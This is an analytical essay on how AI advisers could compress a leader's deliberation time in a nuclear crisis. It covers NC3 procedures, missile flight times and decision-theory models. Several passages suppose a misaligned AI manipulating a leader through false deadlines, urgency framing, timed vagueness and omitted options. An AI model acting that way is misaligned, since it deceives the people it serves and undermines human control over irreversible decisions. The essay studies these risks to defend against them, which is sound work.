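# How advisory AI could compress leaders' deliberation time during a nuclear crisis

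## Who decides on nuclear use, how fast, and where an AI adviser would sit

A leader facing a possible nuclear attack, or a confrontation that could turn into one, relies almost entirely on other people and machines to know what has happened, what the adversary intends, which responses exist and how long each will remain possible. Artificial intelligence (AI) could take over some of that advisory work. An advisory AI informs or recommends but has no power to launch weapons. It could still affect how long a leader thinks before acting. The worry is greatest with a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. No one has documented such a case in a nuclear crisis, so any judgement of the danger has to start from how nuclear decisions work.

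### Who holds the authority

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) dates the first formal statement of this "sole authority" to 1948, and the Department of Defense reaffirmed it in 2024. The president may consult advisers but does not need their agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither Congress nor the military can overrule a launch order, although officers may question whether it is legal. General Mark Milley, when he was the president's chief military adviser, described himself as part of the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. Anyone else can therefore influence the decision only through advice.

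Russia's president also makes the decision on nuclear use. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Russia's system as a vast Cold War system under a single decision-maker. China publishes no launch procedure, but outside analysts generally think the Communist Party's top leadership makes the decision, acting through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

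Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, sensors and links that carries warnings up to the leader and orders down to the forces. The American version has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Many details remain secret. The public account comes from official handbooks, studies for Congress and former officers, and these sources do not always agree.

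### From sensor to order

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's rocket plume at launch, and ground radars pick up the missile later in its flight. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides the process into four steps. Sensors detect and report an event (surveillance); analysts combine the data with intelligence (correlation); staff confirm by voice with the sensor sites whether the data are valid (warning); and commanders judge how likely it is that an attack is in progress (assessment). The system looks for two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar. The assessment for North America also depends on the personal judgement of the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that monitors the continent's airspace.

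Analysts take account of the international situation when they estimate whether a warning is false, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required from the Institute for Defense Analyses. This is sensible and has helped to catch errors in quiet times, but it also means that the same radar track is likely to look more credible in a tense week than in a calm one.

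Speed and certainty trade off against each other even at this early stage. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces. Its drafters assumed that operators could adjust the rate of mistaken reports but never bring it to zero. They wanted almost no errors in warnings of an attack on the American homeland, but accepted more false reports in exchange for faster ones when short-range missiles were aimed at troops in a region. In a crisis, the commander of a regional warning site could also drop a safeguard that required operators to take two separate actions before sending a report. Later orders may have replaced the instruction, but any warning system involves this trade-off.

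If the warning passes these checks, officers convene a series of conference calls with increasingly senior participants. Advisers will probably have talked among themselves before the president joins. Under Cold War procedures described by the National Security Archive, the most senior person on the call decided whether the situation required the president, and this determined when the president's time to deliberate began. Chambers and colleagues report that staff identified every past false missile warning as false before it reached a presidential decision on nuclear use.

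On the call, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders give the president an assessment of the attack, and the head of Strategic Command sets out the options and their consequences. But Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, reports that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes only the president and the head of Strategic Command were on the line. When fewer people take part, the decision depends more on each remaining source of advice.

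A military aide carries the "football", a satchel that holds the war plans and, by Blair's account, a single page showing the main options as a graphic. That page is a choice set, the list of options in front of the person who decides. The president can pick a prepared plan, ask for a new one if time allows, or decline to use nuclear weapons. To order a strike, the president gives an identifying code from a card known as the "biscuit". The Pentagon's command centre then takes a couple of minutes to turn the choice into a short coded order and send it directly to the launch crews. Blair estimated that as many as 400 land-based missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order.

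Chambers and colleagues object to presenting this sequence as a fixed series of steps ending in a launch. In their account, the president and advisers can go back and forth between working out what has happened and revising the options, and a launch is one possible outcome, with no presumption in its favour.

### Minutes or weeks

The time for that back and forth is shortest when sensors warn of incoming missiles, because the United States keeps the ability to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. The alternative is to ride out the attack, waiting until warheads have landed before deciding whether and how to retaliate. To launch on warning, a president must decide while the missiles are in the air, within about half an hour at most. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who estimate that detection,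 conferencing and launch procedures would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide.

Blair, a former missile launch officer who campaigned against the prompt-launch posture, said that in some situations the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds, leaving the president six minutes or less to deliberate and decide. He called this "jamming" the president, and described a chain of command in which everyone expects the president to approve retaliation immediately. Chambers and colleagues write that a president can take as much time as needed, that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning, and that the scripts for these conferences have become more conversational.

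Both accounts can be true of the same conference call, because Blair was describing how exercises run and Chambers and colleagues were describing what a president is free to do. A president who has rehearsed only a hurried call may not think to take more time. Chambers and colleagues found that most of the people likely to take part in such a decision have had very little exposure to the process.

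Other nuclear decisions would unfold over days or weeks, as Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Chambers and colleagues consider a massive strike on American forces the least likely reason for a president to weigh prompt nuclear use. They consider the most likely reason to be a regional war in which an adversary has already used a nuclear weapon. Fear of further strikes, a worsening military position or wavering allies would then build pressure to respond over hours or a few days, but there would be no fixed deadline.

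An adviser can shorten deliberation both when missiles are in flight and when a crisis is still developing. Once missiles are in flight, their flight time limits how far anyone can misstate the time left, but even two minutes may be a large share of the total. In a developing crisis, the deadline depends on a forecast of what the adversary will do next, which a leader cannot check against a missile's flight time. If an adviser predicts the adversary's next move for tomorrow morning instead of next week, the leader has days less to deliberate.

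### Three different lengths of time

Discussions of "decision time" often conflate three quantities. The decision window is the time between a leader's first briefing on a warning and the last moment when forces can still carry out a given option. The stated deadline is the time limit an adviser gives the leader, which may be shorter than the window. Deliberation time is the time the leader spends weighing the decision before committing to it.

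Suppose, with invented numbers, that sensors indicate missiles are heading for American silos. The president's first briefing begins nine minutes before the last moment at which the missiles in those silos could still escape, so the decision window is nine minutes. An adviser says that the president has six minutes, which is the stated deadline. The president listens for two minutes, thinks for three and gives an order, so the deliberation time is three minutes.

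The nine-minute window, however, applied to only one option. Submarines on patrol would survive the attack, so a president could retaliate with their missiles hours later or longer if the communication links held. Each option has its own window, so an adviser who presents the shortest one as the deadline for the whole decision can mislead a president even if every flight time is accurate.

The published figures also refer to different things. The Congressional Research Service estimates a ten-minute window for launching on warning, while Blair's six minutes is a deadline that advisers would press the president to meet. Neither figure measures actual deliberation, since no president has ever had to decide during a real missile attack.

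### Where an AI could enter

Saltini and colleagues, working from open sources, expect AI to be used mainly in the warning system and in decision-support tools. It could enter at points along the same path that a warning takes.

The earliest point where an AI could contribute is in combining sensor data. Software could merge satellite and radar tracks, separate warheads from decoys and confirm a threat sooner, which could give the president more time. But a leader would normally see the resulting level of confidence and not the tracks behind it, so would find it hard to tell if that confidence was too high. An AI could also summarise intelligence reports, choosing which doubts to include in a one-page brief, or estimate the adversary's intentions, such as whether troop movements are an exercise or preparations for a strike.

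Closer to the decision, an AI could draft the options. Saltini and colleagues foresee tools that continuously generate and re-rank possible strikes as new information arrives, and the ranking strongly influences which options a hurried leader considers. Finally, a leader or an aide might ask an AI questions directly, including how much time is left. The AI's answer would then become the stated deadline without passing through an officer.

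Official safeguards deal mostly with the launch itself. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that AI must not replace human judgement in authorising the use of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the US government went further and called for a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it. But a person in that loop can still get most of their information from an AI. Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, warns that decision-makers may not know this is happening, because AI in ordinary intelligence and conventional military systems can shape the reports that later reach a nuclear conference.

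### How an adviser could shorten deliberation

An adviser at any of these points could cut deliberation short in three ways. One is urgency framing, which means presenting the same information so that it seems to demand faster action. The facts may all be accurate, but the framing changes their order, their emphasis or the unit in which the leader hears the time.

An adviser could also press a leader to decide quickly by citing short warning times and treating the fastest launch plan as the normal one. Missiles do fly fast, and plans for launching on warning do exist, so this pressure is hard to challenge, particularly for a leader who does not know the slower plans.

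The remaining way an AI adviser could shorten deliberation is by leaving out time-buying options, which postpone an irreversible step. These include verifying a warning, calling the adversary, dispersing forces or not launching. The Congressional Research Service notes that American bombers could leave their bases early in a crisis and that submarine-based missiles might survive an attack, so a president could delay the response. If no one mentions this, a president may think the only choice is between launching now and losing the ability to launch.

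Human advisers have narrowed choices too, apparently without meaning to deceive. Knight-Boyle describes the memorandum from which President Truman learned about the plans for the atomic bomb in April 1945. In it, General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, described the bomb as a way to end the war sooner and wrote that Japan had always been the expected target. He did not suggest that the president might decide otherwise.

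An AI adviser could hurry a leader on purpose or because it was badly designed. The first case assumes a misaligned AI, which is a strong assumption. But an honest system could have the same effect if its developers rewarded quick answers, trained it on exercises that nearly always end in a launch, or built a display that counts down to the loss of the silos and shows nothing about the submarines. Shanahan adds that people tend to trust machines too much, especially under stress and time pressure, which would make either kind of fault harder to catch. The cause still matters for prevention, because realistic exercises have a fair chance of exposing a design fault that recurs under the same conditions, whereas a misaligned system might behave well in every exercise and differently in a real crisis.

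## How much time missiles and launch plans leave

A leader's time to decide during a missile attack depends on the missiles' flight time and on how long the leader's own side needs to detect them, pass on the warning and carry out an order. Geography and physics largely determine the flight time. The other steps depend on procedure, and because analysts make different assumptions about it, their estimates of a president's decision time range from two or three minutes to nearly ten.

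### Flight times

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, mostly coasting through space. On the standard path, which uses the least energy for a given distance, the warhead climbs more than 1,000 kilometres before falling towards its target (Tracy and Wright, 2021, *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*). Submarines can fire from much closer, and Blair puts the flight time from a forward-deployed submarine to American territory at 15 minutes.

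A submarine crew could cut the flight time further by firing a missile on a depressed trajectory, which is lower and shorter than the usual path. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, gives a flight time of about ten minutes for such an attack on the United States and treats it as the most extreme scenario.

A fast, low flight reduces a missile's range and accuracy. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated the flight times, stress, heating and loss of accuracy that such flights would involve for the American and former Soviet submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) of the time. They found that the missiles could attack bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away, and possibly 3,000. Reaching the bases furthest inland might have required a new, faster booster. Attacking hardened targets, such as missile silos, would have required a warhead that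 could manoeuvre as it re-entered the atmosphere.

The study is more than 30 years old, and Tracy and Wright note that the United States has tested manoeuvring warheads that it could put on existing missiles, but the distinction between soft targets and silos still matters. In Gronlund and Wright's analysis, the fastest attack threatened bombers on the ground and other soft targets, but not the silos, whose vulnerability is the main reason for planning to launch on warning. The missiles of 1992 could not have threatened the silos with a ten-minute flight.

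Flight times between close neighbours are even shorter. In *Early Warning in South Asia*, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) calculated that a ballistic missile could fly between India and Pakistan in as little as five minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates about seven minutes for a Pakistani Shaheen missile to reach New Delhi and less than six for an Indian Pralay to reach Islamabad, and considers it extremely unlikely that a warning would reach either prime minister before the missile landed. Flight times vary more for cruise missiles, which fly through the atmosphere under power. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* gives two to five minutes for India's supersonic BrahMos to reach Pakistani territory, and ten to fifteen for Pakistan's subsonic missiles to reach Indian territory.

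India and Pakistan are so close together that launching on warning is hardly possible. A leader in either country who fears losing nuclear forces before they can be launched would feel pressure to act before the other side fires, with only forecasts to judge whether an attack is imminent.

### A time budget for two attacks

The table below follows two attacks on American silo fields, using Blair's flight times of 30 and 15 minutes. Several of the other entries are approximations:

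- **Detection:** 90 seconds, the figure that the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025) gives for Chinese satellites, used here as a stand-in for American ones.
- **Assessment:** three minutes, the time Blair says warning crews have to give a preliminary judgement after the first sensor reports.
- **Reaching the president:** four minutes, which is purely an assumption.
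- **Briefing:** 30 seconds, the shortest that Blair describes.
- **Execution:** seven minutes. A 1975 RAND report, quoted by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles, the type in American silos, would need about that long after a president's decision to reach high altitude.

| Event | Land-based missile (min:sec) | Submarine-launched missile (min:sec) |
|---|---:|---:|
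| Enemy launch | 0:00 | 0:00 |
| Satellites detect the rocket plume | 1:30 | 1:30 |
| Crews complete a first assessment | 4:30 | 4:30 |
| The president's briefing begins | 8:30 | 8:30 |
| The briefing ends | 9:00 | 9:00 |
| Last useful order to the silos | 23:00 | 8:00 |
| Warheads land | 30:00 | 15:00 |
| **Decision window for silo missiles** | **14:30** | **None** |

In the land-based attack, the president has a decision window of fourteen and a half minutes, which leaves fourteen for deliberation after the briefing. In the submarine attack, the president would have to give the last useful order 30 seconds before the briefing began. Even with a faster launch, allowing Blair's five minutes for execution, the window would be only a minute and a half.

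Published estimates for the land-based attack are much lower than fourteen minutes. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best to weigh the options. Blair estimates six minutes or less, and analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate less than ten. The time needed to confirm that the attack is real could explain much of the difference. The table doesn't include the time ground radars need to detect the missiles or staff need to resolve a doubtful signal. If those steps delayed the briefing by eight minutes, the president would have six and a half minutes to decide. A twelve-minute delay would leave two and a half, close to Lewis's estimate.

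Staff can give the president more time, but weaker evidence, by calling before they have confirmed an attack. Blair wrote in 2018 that Strategic Command was already trying to do this, sometimes before a missile had left the ground, and that presidents had received notice of ambiguous threats several times. An AI that helped decide when to call would therefore affect both how long the president has to decide and how reliable the warning is.

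The execution time is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes an estimate that Minuteman missiles would fire in two minutes, which is compatible with RAND's seven minutes because a missile still has to climb clear of the area after it fires. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction on testing the chain from order to weapon release, in which crews must receive, decode and authenticate the message, then unlock the weapons, within a set time limit. The Pentagon keeps the performance figures secret, so outsiders cannot check this part of any published timeline, and a president on the call would have little chance to check it either.

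### Do hypersonic weapons cut the warning time?

Boost-glide missiles, the hypersonic type most relevant to an intercontinental attack, reach speeds comparable to those of ballistic missiles of similar range. A large rocket carries a glider to very high speed, and the glider then flies unpowered through the upper atmosphere, turning as it goes. Officials and journalists often say hypersonic missiles leave a defender far less time to respond, but with boost-glide missiles any reduction has to come from a shorter path or later detection.

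Tracy and Wright tested the claim by modelling a glider, a ballistic missile on the standard high arc and a ballistic missile on a lower, depressed trajectory, all launched on the same type of rocket. The glider followed a shorter path than the high-arc missile, but air resistance kept slowing it down. A glider that began its glide at six kilometres a second lost half its speed over 6,000 kilometres. Over intercontinental distances, the glider arrived modestly sooner than the high-arc missile but later than the missile on the depressed trajectory. An attacker who cared only about speed would do better with a ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory, a decades-old technology.

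A glider does not delay the first alarm either, because its rocket produces the same kind of bright plume as other large missiles, which infrared satellites can detect at launch. It is less certain that they can follow the glider afterwards, but Tracy and Wright calculated that its hot surface would stay visible to older American satellites for most of the glide and to newer ones for nearly all of it.

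Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, found that that calculation assumed the wrong angle of flight and used a heating formula that did not suit the conditions. In their more detailed simulation, the glider's estimated brightness in the infrared band that the older satellites watch fell from 43 kilowatts per steradian (a measure of the power radiated in a given direction) to about 3, well below the 20 that those satellites need. In the wider band used by the newer satellites, it fell from 370 to about 22, still above their estimated threshold of 6. The older satellites would therefore probably lose the glider once its rocket burned out, while the newer ones could still detect it.

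Tracking a hypersonic glider is harder than spotting a launch, even for newer sensors, because the glider is faint against the warm background of the Earth. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Hypersonic Missiles’ Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable* reports that the US Space Force plans more than 90 warning and tracking satellites in low orbit before the end of the decade, and 27 in medium orbit.

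Gliders affect ground radar more than other warning systems. Radar can detect a ballistic warhead high above the Earth from a great distance, but the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying glider until it is within a few hundred kilometres. A glider that has slowed to three kilometres a second covers 300 kilometres in 100 seconds. Radar near the target might therefore not confirm the attack until less than two minutes before impact, too late to save silo missiles.

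The American warning system looks for agreement between two independent kinds of sensor, satellites and radar. Tracy and Wright conclude that gliders are unlikely to reduce the time to respond by much, which is fair if that time is measured from the first satellite report. But if a leader wants radar confirmation before acting, the time left may be close to zero, and the leader would have to rely on the satellites alone or wait for the warheads to land.

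AI might help fill that gap. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes proposals to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and to look for sensor readings that suggest a faulty instrument. Agahi adds that a system that recognises launches well may still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is an attack.

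An advisory AI could also get basic facts about hypersonic weapons wrong. Tracy and Wright argue that the organisations developing these missiles have promoted exaggerated claims about them, which now appear in news reports, official statements and academic writing. A model trained on that material might report that a hypersonic attack leaves a leader almost no time to respond, even if it was not designed to hurry the decision.

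### Which forces face a deadline

Silo missiles face the clearest deadline, but they are not relevant to every crisis. Blair points out that a strike confined to North Korea would not use them, because they would have to fly over Russia and might provoke a Russian launch. In that case, the silo deadline does not determine how long a president can wait to choose a response.

Bombers carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime, and crews need 12 to 24 hours to load them. Once armed and on alert, bombers have to leave their bases before an attack arrives, but a president can send them up without having decided to use their weapons. The flight to their launch points takes about eight hours.

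Submarines at sea have no comparable deadline. Blair writes that the submarine force can wait months for orders. A submarine needs about 12 to 15 minutes to fire after receiving an order, but those minutes can start after the enemy warheads have landed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative allows "a maximum of eighteen to twenty-eight minutes" for the whole process of warning and decision, apparently by subtracting launch times of 12 minutes for submarines and two for silos from a 30-minute flight. The 18-minute limit would make sense only if submarines had to fire before impact.

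Submarines may survive an attack that kills the leader or cuts communications, but they would then have no one to give them an order. An adviser who says the leader has only minutes to act may therefore be right about the leader's own safety, but the remedy is to move the leader to a survivable command post, which doesn't require a launch. The president's airborne command post carries the codes to issue an order and a five-mile-long antenna for reaching submarines. Blair wants plans to prioritize a quick and safe evacuation, but he also warns that secure communications are far less reliable while the president is on the move. Evacuation would keep the option to retaliate, but it might interrupt the conversation with advisers just when the president needs it.

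In the land-based attack in the table, the president can launch silo missiles only until 23 minutes after the enemy fires. If an adviser presents that as the deadline for the whole decision, the president overlooks the option of waiting to see whether any warheads arrive and still being able to retaliate with submarines.

An adviser could also quote the shortest possible flight time as the likely one. If it plans around a ten-minute submarine attack before anyone has fired, the steps in the table leave no time for a decision after the warning. The leader may conclude that they must decide before the enemy launches, which favours striking first or authorising retaliation in advance. A more typical flight time would not support that conclusion. Misleading the leader this way is harder once missiles are in the air, because sensor crews can see where the missiles came from and estimate when they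 will land.

A leader's staff can guard against both distortions by requiring every stated deadline to include the force it applies to, the launch point, the assumed trajectory and the range of error. They can calculate most of these figures before a crisis and compare them with the AI's answers. A display could show separate times for silos, bombers and command posts, and clearly show that submarines at sea have no launch deadline.

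### What the United States, Russia and China plan for

For decades, the United States has planned for launch on warning, which American officials usually call "launch under attack". A 1968 Air Force history published by the National Security Archive suggested that launching on warning was the best military response to submarine attacks on missile sites. The Carter and Reagan administrations later wrote the option into the nuclear war plan and official policy.

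Official policy distinguishes between having the option and relying on it, as Lewis (2007) also stressed in *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Senate that there would be no formal Nuclear Posture Review, which administrations usually use to set out such policies. He also praised the declaratory policy of President Trump's first term, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*.

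The Pentagon is instead conducting a less formal strategy review. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the planned changes would expand the role of tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes, and possibly reduce the role of some long-range missions. None of these changes would by itself end the option to launch silo missiles on warning.

Russia's published conditions for using nuclear weapons include warning of an attack. According to the news site Firstpost, the doctrine Russia issued in November 2024 lists reliable information about a launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies. *The Implications of Russia's New Nuclear Doctrine* (Schneider, 2025) quotes another condition, reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic vehicles that cross the Russian border. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) interprets this part of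 the update as setting conditions for launch on warning.

The doctrine describes when Russia could use nuclear weapons but does not commit it to doing so. How it is applied depends largely on who decides that the data are reliable. An AI that attached a confidence score to a warning would have no launch authority, but its score could influence whether Russia's leaders thought the condition had been met. The condition on aircraft and drones also covers slower attacks, for which a deadline based on ballistic missile flight times would be far too short.

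China is also building the ability to launch its missiles before an enemy's first strike could detonate. The Department of Defense says that China probably made progress in 2024 towards this ability, which the Pentagon calls "early warning counterstrike". China's satellites can reportedly alert a command center within three to four minutes of an enemy launch, and large ground radars can probably corroborate the alert. The department also believes that China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles intended for this purpose. In December 2024, Chinese forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, which suggested that they could launch rapidly.

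Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, says researchers at the Federation of American Scientists had not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to corroborate the number of loaded silos. The Pentagon may have other intelligence. Gebara (2026), in written testimony to a US House panel in April, went further than the Pentagon report by describing a "policy shift" towards launch on warning. The evidence for a growing capability is stronger than the evidence about what Chinese leaders would do with it, and most of the evidence comes from the American government.

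China still says it will never use nuclear weapons first. Launching on warning fits that promise if the warning is correct, because the enemy has already fired. If China launched on a false warning, it would be using nuclear weapons first while believing it was retaliating. Chinese leaders who once expected to ride out an attack could also have only minutes to decide, with staff who have had only a few years to practise the procedure.

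### Removing the deadline, and the deterrence reply

Critics of launch on warning want to remove the cause of the short deadline. Some propose de-alerting, or changing nuclear forces so that crews cannot launch them within minutes. Others would keep the missiles ready but drop any plan to fire them before an attack lands. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) traces the dispute over these ideas since the Cold War and the defence of prompt launch that developed in response.

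Blair proposed some of the largest changes, wanting the United States to abolish its silo missiles, end launch on warning and rely mainly on submarines. He worried mainly that a president might respond to a false alarm, and he thought six minutes was far too little time to decide. He quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of US strategic forces, who said that military planners had never really accepted waiting out an attack before retaliating and had built a system that pushed the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. President Obama directed the Pentagon to reduce its reliance on launch on warning, but Blair reported that exercises still put the president under the same pressure.

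American plans can also leave other countries' leaders less time to decide. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) criticises the requirement for "damage limitation", which means having enough weapons to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear forces before it can use them. Russian or Chinese leaders who fear such a strike have a reason to launch early. According to press reports cited by the association, Colby wants to give the requirement less weight. If that happens, those leaders might in time feel less need to decide within minutes, although they would have to believe that American forces had changed as well as the policy.

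Defenders of prompt launch reply that the president's short deadline also makes an attack riskier for the attacker. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* argues that an enemy cannot be sure of destroying American silo missiles, because the president might launch them first. The attack could then bring on the retaliation it was meant to prevent. On this view, giving up prompt launch would make a first strike more attractive. De-alerting also carries a risk, because a government that returned its forces to alert during a crisis might appear to be preparing an attack.

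The disagreement depends partly on how well submarines can deter an attack by themselves. If an enemy expects devastating retaliation from the sea, being able to launch the silo missiles before they are destroyed adds less deterrence. That argument weakens if submarines become easier to find, or if an attack could cut their links to the leader. Blair accepted that the links were a problem, and wanted the Pentagon to make protecting the command system its top priority, even if that meant fewer new weapons. Dropping launch on warning before fixing the command system would be riskier than dropping it afterwards.

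The argument for deterrence also requires less haste than leaders seem to practice in the exercises, because an enemy only has to believe that the president might launch in time. A government could keep the ability to launch promptly while training its leaders to wait, although an enemy certain that they would always wait might be less deterred.

Ending launch on warning would remove an adviser's strongest factual reason for telling a president to decide within minutes, but it would do little about deadlines based on forecasts in a slower regional crisis.

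## How an adviser can shorten deliberation without changing the facts

A leader gains nothing by choosing an option at minute two if they can still carry it out at minute eight. If evidence that arrives in the meantime might change their mind, they are better off waiting. Economists apply this reasoning to many decisions that no one can undo, and *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) cites Arrow and Fisher's 1974 work on environmental preservation as a classic application. A missile launch is an extreme case because no one can recall the missile.

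An adviser can hurry a leader who reasons this way only by changing what the leader believes about the time left, the evidence still to come, the stakes or the available options. A simple model shows how much each belief matters.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a warning of incoming missiles has a 10% chance of being real when the leader first hears of it. Staff keep checking, and they expose false alarms at a rate of 0.2 per minute. They never mistake a real attack for a false alarm. They expose 33% of false alarms within two minutes and 80% within eight.

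As the false alarms drop out, the warnings that remain become more credible. The chance that a warning still standing after t minutes is real is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × e^(−0.2t))

where e is about 2.718. That gives 14% at two minutes and 35.5% at eight. Out of 1,000 such warnings, 100 are real attacks. At minute two, 603 false alarms still stand alongside them, and at minute eight only 182 do.

Whether those odds justify a launch depends on the cost of each mistake. Let F be the cost of launching on a false alarm and V the cost of not launching under a real attack. Launching is the better choice when the chance of a real attack multiplied by V is greater than the chance of a false alarm multiplied by F. That happens once the chance of a real attack passes the launch threshold:

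p* = F / (F + V)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The table compares three leaders who weigh the mistakes differently. The losses are averages over all warnings, including those that staff expose in time.

| Cost of not launching under attack (V) | Launch threshold | If the warning stands at 2 minutes | Average loss | If the warning stands at 8 minutes | Average loss |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|---:|
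| Equal to F | 50% | Hold fire | 0.10F | Hold fire | 0.10F |
| 4 times F | 20% | Hold fire | 0.40F | Launch | 0.18F |
| 8 times F | 11% | Launch | 0.60F | Launch | 0.18F |

The leader with the 11% threshold launches at either time if the attack is real, but waiting prevents about 420 launches on false alarms in every 1,000 warnings. The leader with the 20% threshold, if hurried, holds fire at minute two even when the attack is real, because the evidence is still too weak. The leader with the 50% threshold neither gains nor loses from the extra six minutes.

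Deciding faster therefore doesn't always make a launch more likely. An adviser aiming for a launch would want the leader with the 20% threshold to wait a little, until the warning became credible enough to act on.

The example leaves out two complications. A warning becomes more credible with time only if staff are checking it, so six minutes in which nobody looks at new data should not raise anyone's confidence. Waiting can also be risky, because in a real attack the leader could lose the option to act if communications fail or the leader dies before the expected deadline.

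### Changing the deadline, the stakes or the options

In the model, T is the last moment at which the leader can still carry out an option. Suppose T is eight minutes, but an adviser tells the leader it is two. The leader with the 11% threshold will then launch on 67% of false alarms instead of 20%. Pressure based on launch-on-warning plans and short flight times has the same effect, as does falsely presenting the silo deadline as the deadline for every response.

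A nearer deadline also lowers the standard of proof. *Dynamic Persuasion with Outside Information* (Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier, 2020) models a person who must accept or reject an offer before a deadline while news arrives from outside. In the case that closely matches the warning example, news can prove that accepting would be a mistake, and each period without such news makes the offer look better. Early on, the person demands more certainty before accepting, because waiting might bring useful information. This standard falls as the deadline approaches, and in the last period it equals the simple threshold, in nuclear terms F / (F + V). A leader who believes a false deadline therefore applies the lowest standard of proof while better evidence is still on its way.

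Bizzotto and colleagues also found that when outside news is moderately accurate and the deadline is fairly close, a persuader may do better to keep uncertainty high at first and make the case near the end, when the listener is easier to persuade. A misaligned AI could likewise be vague for most of the decision window and emphatic in its last minute, which a leader watching only for early pressure would miss.

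An adviser could also leave T unchanged and understate how much more there is to learn. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* describes how a person's incentive to wait today depends on the information they expect tomorrow. A leader who believes no further evidence is coming has no reason to use the remaining minutes.

This claim is hard to reconcile with confidence in the warning. In the example, a warning that still stands at minute two is more credible only because the checks could have exposed it as false. If staff were exposing false alarms at a rate of 0.02 per minute, the chance of a real attack would still be only 10.4%, too low for any of the three leaders to launch. An adviser pressing for a launch would have to argue that the checks so far were likely to expose a false alarm and that the remaining ones are not. That can be true, for example when satellites have already reported and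 no radar will see the missiles until it is too late. The leader can find out by asking which check comes next and when the result is due.

Urgency framing can work by raising the leader's estimate of either the chance of attack or V. If the leader starts from 20% instead of 10%, the chance at minute two is 27%, and the leader with the 20% threshold launches. Raising that leader's V from four to eight, so that failing to respond seems eight times as bad as a mistaken launch, has the same effect because it lowers the threshold to 11%.

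Neither change gives a careful leader a reason to decide sooner. As long as the option stays open and checks might still expose a false alarm, waiting until minute eight is still better. Fear shortens deliberation only if the leader stops reasoning carefully or believes waiting is dangerous.

However, fear makes a doubtful deadline harder to ignore. At minute two, the leader with the 11% threshold suspects that the stated deadline is false. Waiting until minute eight gives staff a 70% chance of exposing a false warning, but if the attack and the deadline are both real, the leader loses the chance to respond. With the correct starting estimate of a 10% chance of attack, the leader should wait unless the deadline has at least a 53% chance of being genuine. With the inflated estimate of 20%, that figure falls to 23%. Modestly exaggerating both the chance of attack and the urgency can therefore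 persuade a leader not to wait, even when exaggerating only one would not.

An adviser can raise V by leaving out options, without saying anything false about it. If no one mentions the submarines, the leader may put V at eight times F. For a leader who has them in mind, V is much smaller, perhaps no greater than F. The threshold then rises from 11% to 50%, and the leader holds fire at both two and eight minutes. The submarine option also has the latest deadline, so leaving it out makes the decision window seem shorter.

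Political scientists have studied this control over the options in elections. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who wants to spend as much as possible and proposes a public budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback budget fixed by law takes effect. The worse that fallback is for the voters, the larger the budget they will accept.

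A voter who would most like a school budget of 100, and who dislikes overspending and underspending equally, will accept anything up to 120 if rejection means a budget of 80. If rejection means a budget of 40, the same voter, with the same preferences, will accept up to 160. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the model in Oregon, where a school district's fallback budget depended on what it had spent in 1916.

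A leader who must choose between launching now and losing the ability to launch is in a similar position, because a terrible fallback makes a bad proposal look acceptable. Unlike Romer and Rosenthal's official, an adviser may also be able to change what the leader believes the fallback to be. But the leader can ask for another option, while Romer and Rosenthal's voters cannot put the budget of 100 they want on the ballot. An adviser's control over the leader's options therefore depends on the leader not knowing what is missing or not having time to ask. Officials could weaken that control by agreeing before any crisis on a list of options that would give the leader more time, and keeping the list separate from the AI.

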